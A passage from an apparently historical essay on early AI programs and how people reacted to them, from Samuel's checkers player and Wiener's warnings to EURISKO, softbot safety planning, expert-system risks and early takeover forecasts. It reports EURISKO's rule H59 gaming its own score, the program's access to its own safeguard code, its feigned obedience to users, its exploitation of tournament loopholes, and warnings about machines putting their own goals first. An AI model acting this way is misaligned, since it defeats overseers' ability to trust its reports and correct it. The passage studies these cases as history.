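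Samuel's program therefore learned, chose moves by their predicted consequences and acted over many steps, though only on a checkerboard. Within the game it meets the definition of a goal-directed agent, because it would have chosen differently if its moves had led to different positions. Yet according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, strong players thought its main weakness was the lack of a sustained strategy or "deep objective".

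Its best-known victory, over a strong player named Robert Nealey in 1962, also looks less impressive now. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* replays the game with Chinook, a much stronger program, and finds that Nealey made a losing move in a drawn position. Samuel's program then made a terrible blunder, which nobody had pointed out in print, but Nealey did not take advantage of it.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

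Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The checkers program troubled him much more than it did its programmer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacks the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He wrote that learning machines could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and so "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

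His argument applied even to a machine without a will. When a machine learns, its designer loses track of how it reaches its conclusions, and the machine works much faster than people do. People with an off switch may therefore not find out in time that they need to use it. The only protection left, he argued, is to be sure at the start that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

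Wiener illustrated this with a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, since enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. In his peacetime example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In one story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after his son dies in a factory accident.

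This is good early evidence for the main explanation, because Wiener gave a program's learning as a reason for alarm. But the bottle factory would be just as dangerous without learning, as long as it was fast and had the wrong target. Wiener had also told the story of the £200 in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, years before Samuel's program learned anything. The checkers player probably gave him a better example of a fear he already had.

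Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a piece partly reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, only what has been put into a machine comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. In Samuel's view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

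Samuel's reply works better against people who feared a machine with a will than against Wiener. The bottle factory ruins its owner because it does exactly what he put in. Samuel's own remark about give-away checkers makes the same point on a smaller scale, since one wrong sign would have made the program steadily better at the wrong game. "Put in" also has to be read broadly to cover what the program learned. Samuel supplied the aim, the candidate measures and the learning procedure, but he did not supply the corrections when, in one series of tests, 13 or 14 games of play showed that many of the starting weights had the wrong sign.

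Samuel kept this view in his later writing. Samuel (1962) begins *Artificial Intelligence* by saying that the subject is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) writes that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that these fears had proved "largely unjustified".

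The same comments suggest that Samuel's own calm did not depend on computers being weak. He pointed out that computers had far exceeded the limits Wiener expected in 1952, and that a chip one centimetre square would soon hold a million circuit elements. This growth did not worry him. But he was judging computers in general, and very few of those in use in 1981 learned anything.

### What the public made of learning machines

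Newspapers covered Wiener's lecture, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". A few years later, in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) sorted the public's worries about computers into three: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become clever enough to reduce people to a humiliating inferior role, and that people would hand them important decisions.

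Burck's explanation of the fear of inferiority is close to the main explanation. He wrote that people had this fear because computers could already learn after a fashion, show purposeful behaviour in a narrow sense, and sometimes act in ways their programmers did not expect, and because research would probably improve all three abilities. Readers of business magazines in 1964 could therefore connect learning and purpose with danger, but they mostly had in mind machines outclassing people, not machines pursuing aims that conflict with ours.

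The psychologist Ulric Neisser had almost the opposite worry. He told Burck's readers that computer intelligence was "shallowly motivated". He argued that a person who makes decisions is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, while a computer is reliable only in situations its programmer anticipated. Neisser thought this brittleness, the same weakness McCarthy later found in MYCIN, was most serious where computers helped make social or military decisions.

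Samuel, whom Burck also interviewed, expected future programs to modify their own rules and even to design more powerful machines. He still saw no threat, because people would first have to understand how to instruct them. He did allow that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he thought the chance of building one was about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

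### Shakey and the "electronic person"

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built and operated between 1966 and 1972. It used a television camera and touch sensors to find its way around specially prepared rooms, where it pushed large blocks from place to place. It planned these tasks before carrying them out.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) explains the early approach to robot planning. Researchers described the situation in logic, with statements such as "the robot is at place Y" and "the book is on the table". They had the computer prove that the robot could be at the book, and the steps of the proof served as a plan. Each additional statement gave the computer many more combinations to try, so even simple problems could overwhelm it.

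Shakey's planner, STRIPS, reduced this burden by describing each action by what it required and what it changed. To push a block through a doorway, for example, the robot had to be next to the block. Afterwards, the block was in the new room and no longer in the old one. STRIPS compared the goal with the current situation, searched for an action that would remove some of the difference, and turned any unmet requirement of that action into a new goal.

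Shakey's goal was to bring about a particular state of the room, whereas MYCIN's was to answer a question. If somebody moved a block while Shakey was working, the robot could detect that its plan no longer fitted the situation and make a new one. It was therefore a goal-directed agent in the full sense. It learned very little, although a later version could store a successful plan in general form and reuse it.

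In November 1970, *Life* magazine introduced Shakey to its readers as the first electronic person. The article, by Brad Darrach, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist within three to eight years, and that people would be lucky if such machines kept them as pets. Minsky maintained that both were misquotations. Burck had reported a much more cautious forecast in 1964, when Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

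The *Life* article is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but it shows what a mass-market magazine was willing to print about a robot with goals. Shakey was slow and harmless, and the frightening passages were about its supposed successors. The article predicted that these would arrive very soon, so the distance explanation fits this case at least as well as the main explanation.

### How EURISKO rewrote its own rules

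EURISKO had more of the four features than any of these programs. Douglas Lenat dates the idea to 1976 in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program. He had just written AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM rediscovered prime numbers, but Johnson reports that its proportion of worthwhile concepts later fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that AM needed new heuristics for the new subjects it had reached, and decided to build a program that could discover them.

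EURISKO stored each concept as a record with labelled slots. One slot, called Worth, held a number from 0 to 1,000. In a war game about space fleets, the record for "energy gun" started with a Worth of 500. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a fleet could buy enough armour to make these guns useless. Ships that carried them kept losing, and the gun's Worth fell to 100.

Heuristics were also records with slots and a Worth, so the program could apply its heuristics to one another. Lenat gives an example:

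1. A rule called H12 had succeeded many times. Another rule advised trying to generalise anything that worked so well.
2. EURISKO generalised H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or".
3. The new version seemed relevant much more often but turned out to be no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tested them in later work and kept the ones that helped.

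Lenat applied EURISKO to eight fields, including number theory, microchip design and Lisp, the language he wrote it in. The program therefore had some breadth as well as the ability to learn, though people first had to type in the basic concepts of each field. It also used the results of its earlier choices to make new ones, and it acted over many steps, both in simulated battles and on its own code.

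### Two tournament victories

In the annual contest for the war game Traveller, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He gave EURISKO 146 concepts from the rulebooks and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, and let it fight simulated battles for about 1,300 hours of computer time. Every 12 hours or so he checked the results, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited 60% of the result to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

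The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Opponents typically brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO's fleet with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. After three more exchanges, EURISKO's fleet had 46 ships and the enemy had one. EURISKO's fleet won the national title in July 1981, and several opponents resigned almost at once.

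Lenat admitted that EURISKO had won by finding loopholes in the rules and had discovered very little about real naval warfare. When a shot hit a ship's crew, for instance, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each a crew of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought the program found such tricks because it lacked common sense and so had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

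MYCIN's cholera advice also came from a lack of common sense, but in that case the rules left out relevant knowledge. EURISKO was searching for ways to win, and its search exploited the program's lack of common sense. Lenat did not mind, since he wanted to win the tournament.

The organisers minded more, and changed the rules for 1982 to remove the loopholes. EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships that experienced players had jeered at. In his paper Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 contest, but he told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to discontinue the tournament if he entered and won again, and he stayed away. The organisers were protecting their game, and neither account mentions anyone at the tournaments being afraid of the program.

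### H59 and the protected code

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote for itself, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why it scored so well. They monitored it and eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Its score rose because it was credited with discoveries that other rules had made.

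This was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Lenat introduces the episode as one of two strange "bugs". In the other, EURISKO produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which solved the problem. When the program worked on Lisp, it also found an operation that wrecked the environment it was running in, which was also hard to stop. Lenat calls EURISKO's progress on Lisp "entertaining".

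Lenat was equally relaxed about whether the program or the user was in charge. "EURISKO always has the initiative; the user can request but never demand," he wrote. A user's instruction went onto the program's list of tasks with a very high priority, but another task could still come first. The program interrupted its work promptly for users only because some of its rules defined this as courtesy, and it could in principle change those rules. It also kept simple models of its users. According to Lenat, AI researchers enjoyed watching a program that kept full control, while for mathematicians it had to "simulate being a quite subservient program".

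Lenat presents all of this as good interface design. He had EURISKO pretend to be obedient so that outside experts would enjoy working with it. This pretence, together with the program's ability to rewrite its own code and inflate its own score, may alarm readers who know the later literature on misalignment, but nothing in Lenat's account suggests that EURISKO was hiding a plan.

Nobody had written H59 by hand, but Lenat could still read it to see how it got its high score, just as people could read MYCIN's rules. This readability may have done as much to keep people calm as any of the four features, though it is not one of them.

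### Software agents that could delete files

By the early 1990s, researchers were building programs that carried out a user's requests by running commands on real computers. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, called such a program a "softbot" and described how one might go wrong. A user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds but deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. In another example, a construction robot fills a hole in a road but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

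Both machines follow their instructions, but they cause harm because a planner accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the goal and ignores side effects that its designers did not specify. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of instruction to make planners account for such effects.

The first, *dont-disturb*, protects a condition throughout a plan. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start, Wⱼ its state after step j, and C the condition. A plan is safe if, for every particular case of C, such as a particular file:

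if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ for every step j

C might be the condition "this file is on backup tape or still on the disk". The agent does not have to make a condition true if it was already false when the agent started, so any set of these instructions is consistent. *Restore* is weaker, requiring only that the condition be true again when the plan ends, as when a person closes a drawer after looking in it.

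*Dont-disturb* took strict priority over a user's request, which took strict priority over *restore*. Suppose the planner considers deleting an unsaved paper to free space. It checks the command's effects against every protected condition and finds a conflict. It can copy the paper to tape first, or reject the command and look for another way to free the space. If no safe plan exists, the softbot should refuse the request.

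Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have solved the problem. Their method assumed that the agent had complete and correct information, that nothing else changed the world while it worked, and that every action had a predictable result. They also asked how an agent should limit damage that its task makes unavoidable. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

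### Agency without alarm

The softbot learned nothing. It was a hand-built symbolic planner, a descendant of Shakey's, yet it prompted a clearer warning than EURISKO did.

| Program | Learned | Chose by consequences | Environment | Several fields | Recorded reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers player | Yes | Yes | A checkerboard | No | Alarm from Wiener, calm from Samuel |
| Shakey | Very little | Yes | Prepared rooms | No | Press excitement, with alarm about later machines |
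| EURISKO | Yes | Yes | Simulations and its own code | Yes | Admiration, amusement, annoyed organisers |
| Softbot | No | Yes | Real computer files | Many tasks on one computer | A call for built-in safety limits |

EURISKO seems to have caused the least alarm, although it should have caused the most if alarm depended simply on the number of features a program had. Learning and self-modification were therefore not enough to frighten the people who knew the program, even when one of its rules gamed its own evaluation. Lenat was amused, as the weakness explanation predicted, whereas the main explanation predicted that he would be uneasy.

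The main explanation accounts better for whether people saw any aims in the machine. Johnson gave EURISKO "a mind of its own" in his title and wrote that H59 "had learned how to cheat". Lenat wrote of the program's courtesy and initiative. McCarthy had called MYCIN stubborn, but cheating implies something to gain, and people easily talked that way once a program was working to raise a score. The features seem to have changed how people described the program without making them afraid of it.

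Unlike EURISKO, the softbot could damage something people cared about. EURISKO's results were a list of imaginary ships, which Lenat took to a games tournament. Weld and Etzioni wrote their paper because agents were about to enter "environments where they can do some real damage". Wiener's examples, a war and a bankrupt factory, also had high stakes, but he had to invent them because the real program only played checkers. A program's ability to choose actions by their consequences, combined with direct access to something valuable, explains the warnings better than its ability to learn.

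The evidence about EURISKO is thin, however. It comes mainly from the program's author, who had good reason to present H59 as a bug he had fixed, and from one admiring journalist. A colleague might have worried without saying so in print, as the research-culture explanation would predict. The idea was available, since Minsky published a warning about goal-seeking machines in 1984, the year of Johnson's article.

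## What people feared from expert systems at the time

By the late 1980s, expert systems had spread to so many fields that lawyers, philosophers, journalists and some AI researchers were writing about the harm they might do. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, listed 20 programs from a single conference that year, including systems for assigning airport gates, managing pension funds, evaluating staff and analysing military threats. Rosenberg and others mostly expected harm from bad advice or misuse, and they held employers, doctors, programmers and generals responsible.

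### Jobs and professional standing

Margaret Boden, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, predicted that AI would decimate traditional factory and clerical jobs (in Trappl and Vasko, 1983, *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*). She was unsure whether enough new jobs would replace them, because AI could do any work that did not require personal human contact. She also expected medical and legal programs to lower the standing of specialists, since a nurse with a good program might do part of a specialist's work. She saw some advantage in that, because the public would depend less on professionals.

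*Laying Down The Law To Robots* (Gemignani, 1984) describes a scenario in which computers learn to program themselves and design their successors, and even the technical elite lose their jobs. After several generations, the most skilled scientists would no longer understand how the machines worked. Gemignani mentioned this in a passage about unemployment, though readers today may well see it as a loss of control.

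Rosenberg worried about the quality of work as well as the amount. He thought employees might lose skills and chances of promotion, and might have to adapt to seriously deficient programs that vendors advertised as intelligent. He added that protecting workers had not usually been the main reason for introducing new machines.

A program can replace a clerk without having aims of its own. But people who expected expert systems to change medicine and law evidently did not think the programs were too weak to matter. This is only weak evidence against the simplest form of the weakness explanation, because much of what these writers predicted depended on better programs than existed at the time.

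### Advice that looked better than it was

In 1989 the Council for Science and Society, a British charity that studied the social effects of science, published *The Benefits and Risks of Knowledge Based Systems* (Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues, 1989). "Knowledge-based systems" was another name for expert systems. The report's working party included Sherman, Sieghart, Boden and the AI researcher Alan Bundy. Three people reviewed the report for a specialist journal in *Book reviews* (Ravetz, Neale and colleagues, 1990).

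John Nicholls of Oxford University, in his review in *Book reviews*, was the most worried about trust. He wrote that designers deliberately made these programs seem natural and human, so their mistakes were more believable than those of ordinary software. He argued that showing users the program's chain of reasoning would not help much, because few could judge it and it would mainly strengthen their impression that the program was right. By that argument, explanations like MYCIN's could have made doctors less critical of its advice.

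Nicholls also objected to the working party's language. Its first chapter lists "reason", "explain" and even "contemplate" among the things a knowledge-based system can do. The working party immediately called this list wishful, but Nicholls thought the damage had been done, and he hoped that primary schools would not teach children to talk about programs in this way. Boden worried about the human tendency to treat machines as people. She reported predictions that AI systems would become substitutes for human company. She thought these predictions greatly underestimated the technical difficulties, but that some human relationships might still suffer. Both writers expected people to credit programs with more of a mind than they had. They feared that this would lead to misplaced trust or loneliness, and neither suggested that the program might have plans of its own.

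Boden's account also shows that expert systems were not always easy to understand. A large program took a team several person-years to build, and its original programmers might since have retired or died, so even computer scientists found it hard to evaluate or change. The interactions between rules became too difficult to control as more rules were added. Jerome Ravetz's review of the proceedings of a 1988 Copenhagen seminar on the safety of expert systems quotes a speaker as saying "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand".

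People could read each rule in an expert system, but they could not necessarily predict what hundreds of rules would do together. This complicates the idea that they stayed calm because they could read the rules. A large rule base was close to the incompletely known machines for which McCarthy found mental language most useful. Yet Boden's remedy was better documentation, and opacity alone does not seem to have made people think that a program was pursuing a goal.

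Rosenberg's concern about trust was political. If a program contained one expert's account of a subject, he feared, people might come to treat that account as the only correct one, even where specialists had never agreed. He compared the result to a state religion. He wrote that officials already defended their decisions by appealing to an infallible computer, and that expert systems would give them a stronger excuse.

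### Judgement that should stay human

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could perform them. Rosenberg quotes his view that some applications "ought not be undertaken at all" or call for the utmost caution. Weizenbaum called the worst of these obscene, including a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer and any attempt to replace human work that depends on respect, understanding and love. He also warned against applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee.

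Weizenbaum's main objection was to the people who wanted to hand such work over to a machine, so a better program would not have answered it. His argument did not require the machine to have any aims.

Gemignani tested a similar intuition with an imaginary robot judge. The machine reads a suspect's mind, reaches a verdict without error and, in a capital case, carries out a painless execution. Gemignani expected most readers to find this repugnant and went through the possible reasons:

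- *Machines are unreliable.* People are no more reliable, he replied, and a machine could digest far more evidence.
- *Justice requires discretion.* Programmers might be able to include mitigating circumstances.
- *Nobody can punish a machine.* Human judges rarely face removal from office either.
- *A machine lacks the standing to judge a person.* Gemignani thought this might be the most troubling part, because people still saw themselves as the highest form of creation.

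Nothing in this list involves the robot wanting anything. Gemignani added that the decision-making computer, the precursor of the robot judge, already existed, and he discussed expert systems as examples. He saw little reason to stop patients from using medical programs directly once the programs had proved more reliable than the doctors supervising them.

### Programs allowed to act alone

The 1989 working party thought that expert systems worked best as knowledgeable assistants to human experts. Its gravest warnings were about autonomous decision systems, which take consequential actions with no human authority in between. It worried most about military systems, because their errors could be so serious and secrecy hid their development from the public.

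The computer journalist David Tebbutt described the report's examples for a wider readership. In *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989), he asked whether a program should act alone when it "thinks" that missiles are on their way or that a reactor is about to melt down, since people might be too slow to respond. In finance, the danger was that all the trading programs would sell and none would buy, so that "the entire market would sink like a rock". In an earlier column, *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (Tebbutt, 1988), he quoted the working party as saying that nobody could realistically test a system for managing battles, so nobody would know whether it worked until it was too late.

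Tebbutt also summarised five ways in which an expert system could fail:

1. The information in it is wrong.
2. Its rules are unreliable.
3. The program and the user mean different things by the same term.
4. It goes wrong when it receives an unexpected input.
5. The people its conclusions affect do not share the values on which it is based.

The last of these is close to what researchers now call misalignment. But the builders had written in the values themselves, and Tebbutt concluded that the people who built and installed such systems would "have a lot to answer for".

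Even so, the working party was "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous or undesirable applications. It made thirteen recommendations, including education, industry standards and codes of practice. Richard Thomas of the University of Leeds wrote in his review that the conclusion seemed justified on current knowledge, but that only time would tell, as it had with asbestos and high-rise flats. He wished the working party had excluded safety-critical uses altogether. Hawkins, who worked in industry, pointed out that ordinary software carried many of the same risks. He also worried that British firms that did not use expert systems might lose business to competitors that did.

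Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, had already taken a stricter position than the working party. He addressed an AI conference about programs for narrow tasks, from diagnosis to launching missiles on warning of an attack, and argued that nobody should let them act unsupervised. He reasoned as follows:

1. For some systems, realistic field tests are impossible. Nobody can stage a nuclear attack to see how the launch program responds.
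2. Simulations can show that a program follows its specification. But people build the simulation from the same categories as the specification, so it cannot reveal a relevant factor that both leave out.
3. A thermostat is safe to leave alone because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters. For more complex tasks, somebody can usually ask "But what if…?" and name a factor that the designers omitted.
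4. People can bring in a consideration that is normally irrelevant. A special-purpose program cannot.

Thompson cited a real case from 1960, when an American early-warning system, working exactly as specified, raised an alert because its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon.

He thought automatic control of the power grid was probably worth the risk, since failures were fairly rare and unlikely to kill many people. But he warned that adding a person to an automatic system was not enough if that person only pressed a button when a light came on.

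Thompson's argument was about control, but he thought narrow programs were dangerous because they had too little intelligence, which is the reverse of a concern that is now common. He held that any complex task with an appreciable effect on people required at least roughly human general intelligence. By this reasoning, working across many domains, one of the four features, would have made a machine safer to leave unsupervised. Thompson still wanted proof of the machine's judgement and moral sense, and the only test he trusted was whether it could pass as human in ordinary life.

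### The program in court

If an expert system injured somebody, a court would have to decide who should pay. Frank explained in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two* (1988) that courts looked at the manufacturer, seller and user of a harmful device, and considered the device itself only as evidence of what those people had done.

Liability for injuries depended largely on whether a program was a product or a service. Under strict liability, a firm that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the firm was careful, while a firm that provides a service is liable only for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. Frank thought that an expert system built for one client looked more like a service, while later copies sold to many users might count as products. No court had yet decided the question in an injury case.

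Frank argued that a doctor who harms a patient by following a diagnostic program's advice takes full responsibility towards the patient. Blaming the program would mean admitting to having let a computer practise medicine, which only licensed people may do. The doctor could sue the developer to recover the money, but would probably have to prove negligence, because strict liability generally covers physical injury and property damage, not purely financial losses like the doctor's. The doctor would also have to show that the program was defective. A wrong diagnosis might not be enough, since the law requires human doctors only to be reasonable, not always right.

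In this example the expert system advises a professional, who deals with the patient. Frank also considered whether a computer could be an expert witness. He concluded that it could not yet give the required assurance of truthfulness, because no machine was capable of "anything resembling voluntary moral choice". He expected the standards for people and machines to begin to merge as their tasks grew similar. Courts would then directly examine the behaviour of systems capable of judgement, although a person or a company would still pay.

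This treatment is only weak evidence that people saw no agency in expert systems. Courts look for a defendant who can pay, whatever they think of the machine. Employers, for example, have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even though everyone agrees that employees have their own aims.

### Machines as legal persons

A few writers wanted to give machines legal status. In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, Lehman-Wilzig (1981) wrote that the old story of a creature turning on its creator had only recently become possible, and sorted the harmful behaviour of intelligent machines into four categories. In *Responsible Computers?*, Wilks (1985) discussed how blame and punishment might apply to computers. But according to *The Legal Rights of Robots*, when a computer forged cheques using false data from human accomplices, prosecutors charged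 the accomplices.

Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, made one of the fullest arguments for change. He began with Frankenstein's monster and the feeling that people had lost control of their creations, but his cases were more modest. In one, a Mr Stagg deposited $608 at a cash machine, and his deposit slip carried the wrong date. When he asked the bank to correct his account, it accused him of theft. He spent two days in jail and eventually settled for $50,000.

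Wein argued that some unattended machines should count as "legal agents", a status between a tool and a full person. Nobody thinks of holding a hammer liable when someone hits a pedestrian with it, but courts sometimes reached a different result when a machine carried out a transaction than when a person did. Wein inferred that such machines already had something like duties of their own but no rights, which made them "incomplete" legal persons.

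This status did not require the machine to want anything. Wein took from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that a legal person is whatever has rights and duties, so a cash machine could qualify for some form of legal status without any mental life. His main candidate for a machine with duties was an automatic defibrillator, which monitors heart patients and treats them when necessary, whereas MYCIN could only have advised someone else to act.

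The philosopher William Bechtel came closer to the main explanation. He argued that a computer system that operates in an environment and adapts its responses to it has the features people consider when they hold one another responsible. Expert systems like MYCIN and XCON could not adapt in this sense. In 1992, Solum wrote in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* that no existing program had abilities that would justify a serious court inquiry into whether it was a person.

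### Warnings about machines that did not exist

A few writers did warn about machines with aims. Minsky (1984), in *Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names*, predicted that people would stop programming computers in detail. They would instead express their wishes to huge programs that wrote the necessary code. He saw three risks:

- Whoever leaves the choice of means to a servant may discover too late that the servant has misunderstood the goal.
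- People do not have the clear and consistent wishes that they imagine.
- The "ultimate risk" would come from goal-achieving programs that use learning and "self-evolution" to make themselves more powerful. The slightest careless error in their design could lead them to put their own goals before ours.

This is very close to later arguments about AI risk. Minsky's third risk combines learning with the pursuit of goals, as the main explanation predicts. But he was writing about future programs in an epilogue to a novel, and his examples of machines with dangerous goals came from science fiction and classic tales such as *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*.

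The British statistician I. J. Good had written about future machines since 1959. His best-known argument, from 1965, was that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In 1970 he hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he proposed a machine that would work out general theories of ethics from many examples of behaviour that people called ethical. It would learn its values from these examples instead of having the conclusions entered as rules.

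The mathematician Jack Schwartz was a critic of AI, but he wrote in 1987 that if people could create artificial intelligence at all, it might quickly lead to superintelligences that could make plans and act on them at overwhelming speed. A year later the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threatened human existence, because even machines as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. He wanted to build them anyway, because he thought a culture that stopped growing would eventually fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster. Both were writing about machines at or above the human level.

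Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tried to calculate how fast such a change might happen. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of inductive inference known as algorithmic information theory, imagined adding artificial computer scientists to the human ones. Let *c* be the size of the combined community, which starts at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on new machines. Then:

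dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that the community grows faster when machines are cheaper. The second means that machines get cheaper faster when more researchers are working on them. Solomonoff set *A* at about 0.173, so that computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed at its original size. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

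The squared term makes *c* reach infinity in a finite time. If *R* is 0.1, so that each year's spending initially buys a tenth of the original community's capacity, this takes about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought that a hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely, after which a century's worth of inventions might arrive in a single year.

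Solomonoff feared that people would misuse new technology they had no time to understand, as he thought they had misused nuclear energy. He hoped the machines would help by explaining inventions and predicting their effects. He mentioned expert systems mainly as a distraction, because their commercial success was drawing good graduate students away from general theory. He also doubted that expert systems could advance far if they imitated only conscious reasoning.

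By Solomonoff's likelier estimates, a machine with human ability in several fields was roughly 10 to 40 years away. He was mostly excited about this, although the distance explanation predicts that he would have been worried. His forecast also did not lead him to see aims in the expert systems of his time.

### Reading the silence

All five writers who expected intelligent machines to transform or threaten human life had future machines in mind, while the writers who examined actual expert systems worried about errors, jobs, trust and responsibility. This division is clear in these texts, but they are a selection. Lawyers write about liability because that is their job, and a working party on present risks will tend to report present risks. People who felt uneasy about a program at work left few records.

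Silence about a danger can mean that nobody thought of it, or that people thought of it and found it absurd, too distant or embarrassing. LaChat wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986) that philosophers and theologians had been almost silent about AI. He was interested in how people should treat an artificial person, and he expected most ethicists to find such moral questions trivial or far-fetched. He described Weizenbaum as "increasingly isolated" among AI researchers, which fits the research-culture explanation. LaChat also suspected that the public's amusement at AI research hid considerable disquiet, so calm articles may not reflect what most people felt.

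Some experts also had a financial reason to sound confident. The New York Review of Books noted that Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote an enthusiastic book about the coming generation of intelligent computers, had co-founded two companies that sold AI software.

If culture had been suppressing alarm, private papers should contain more of it than published work. In 1976 McCarthy sent Minsky comments on a draft paper that discussed science-fiction dangers, and he was about as calm in them as in his published work. He agreed that nobody should give operational powers to a poorly understood program if its actions could cause a disaster. But he thought that giving programs human-like motives would be difficult and inappropriate, and that the real dangers would differ from those in stories. This is only one letter, so it is weak evidence against suppression.

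By the 1990s some academics were openly discussing machine takeover. Bryson and Kime, in *Just Another Artifact*, describe a 1995 workshop at Tufts University whose participants discussed a future in which machines made all critical decisions and inevitably judged humanity not worth supporting. When Rodney Brooks suggested this might not happen, somebody called him "conservative". Bryson and Kime thought such fears were exaggerated and that the real danger was misuse by people. They attributed the fears to people identifying too closely with machines that display language, mathematics or reason.

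Bryson and Kime also mention expert systems, as an example of AI that people already used responsibly. Computer manufacturers used them to check circuit designs, and then built and tested the circuits. The essay discusses machine takeover openly, yet it presents expert systems only as a reassuring case. Their diagnosis does not explain this well, since expert systems were the machines most closely associated with reasoning in words.

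*Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001) says the earlier debate about AI and ethics declined in the late 1980s, around the time buyers were losing confidence in expert systems. It argues for reopening the debate because public attitudes to risk were changing and because robots and software agents could now make socially significant decisions autonomously. The new reason for concern was autonomous action rather than learning in particular, as it had been for Weld and Etzioni a few years earlier. The 1989 working party would still have recognized the article's main questions: which decisions people should delegate to machines, how to regulate the machines, and who is liable when they go wrong.

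## The neural networks of the 1980s as an intermediate case

In the second half of the 1980s, as buyers were losing confidence in expert systems, many researchers turned to connectionism, the study of intelligence through networks of simple units that learn the strengths of their connections. These networks learned from data instead of following rules that people had written, which gave them one of the four features that MYCIN and XCON lacked. Most of them only turned an input into an output, so they can help show whether learning was enough to make people see goals in a machine.

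Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, recalled that some early researchers had hoped networks of neuron-like parts would organise themselves. The results disappointed them, and most of the field moved to symbolic AI. By 1988 networks were popular again, and Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that conferences and new books on the subject were appearing almost daily.

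### One step of backpropagation

The revival owed much to a training method called backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams set out in 1986. It works on networks with several layers. Input units receive the data, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie between them. Each connection multiplies the signal it carries by a number called its weight. A unit adds up the signals that reach it to get a total, E, and then outputs

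s = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

This value is close to 0 when E is very negative and close to 1 when E is large.

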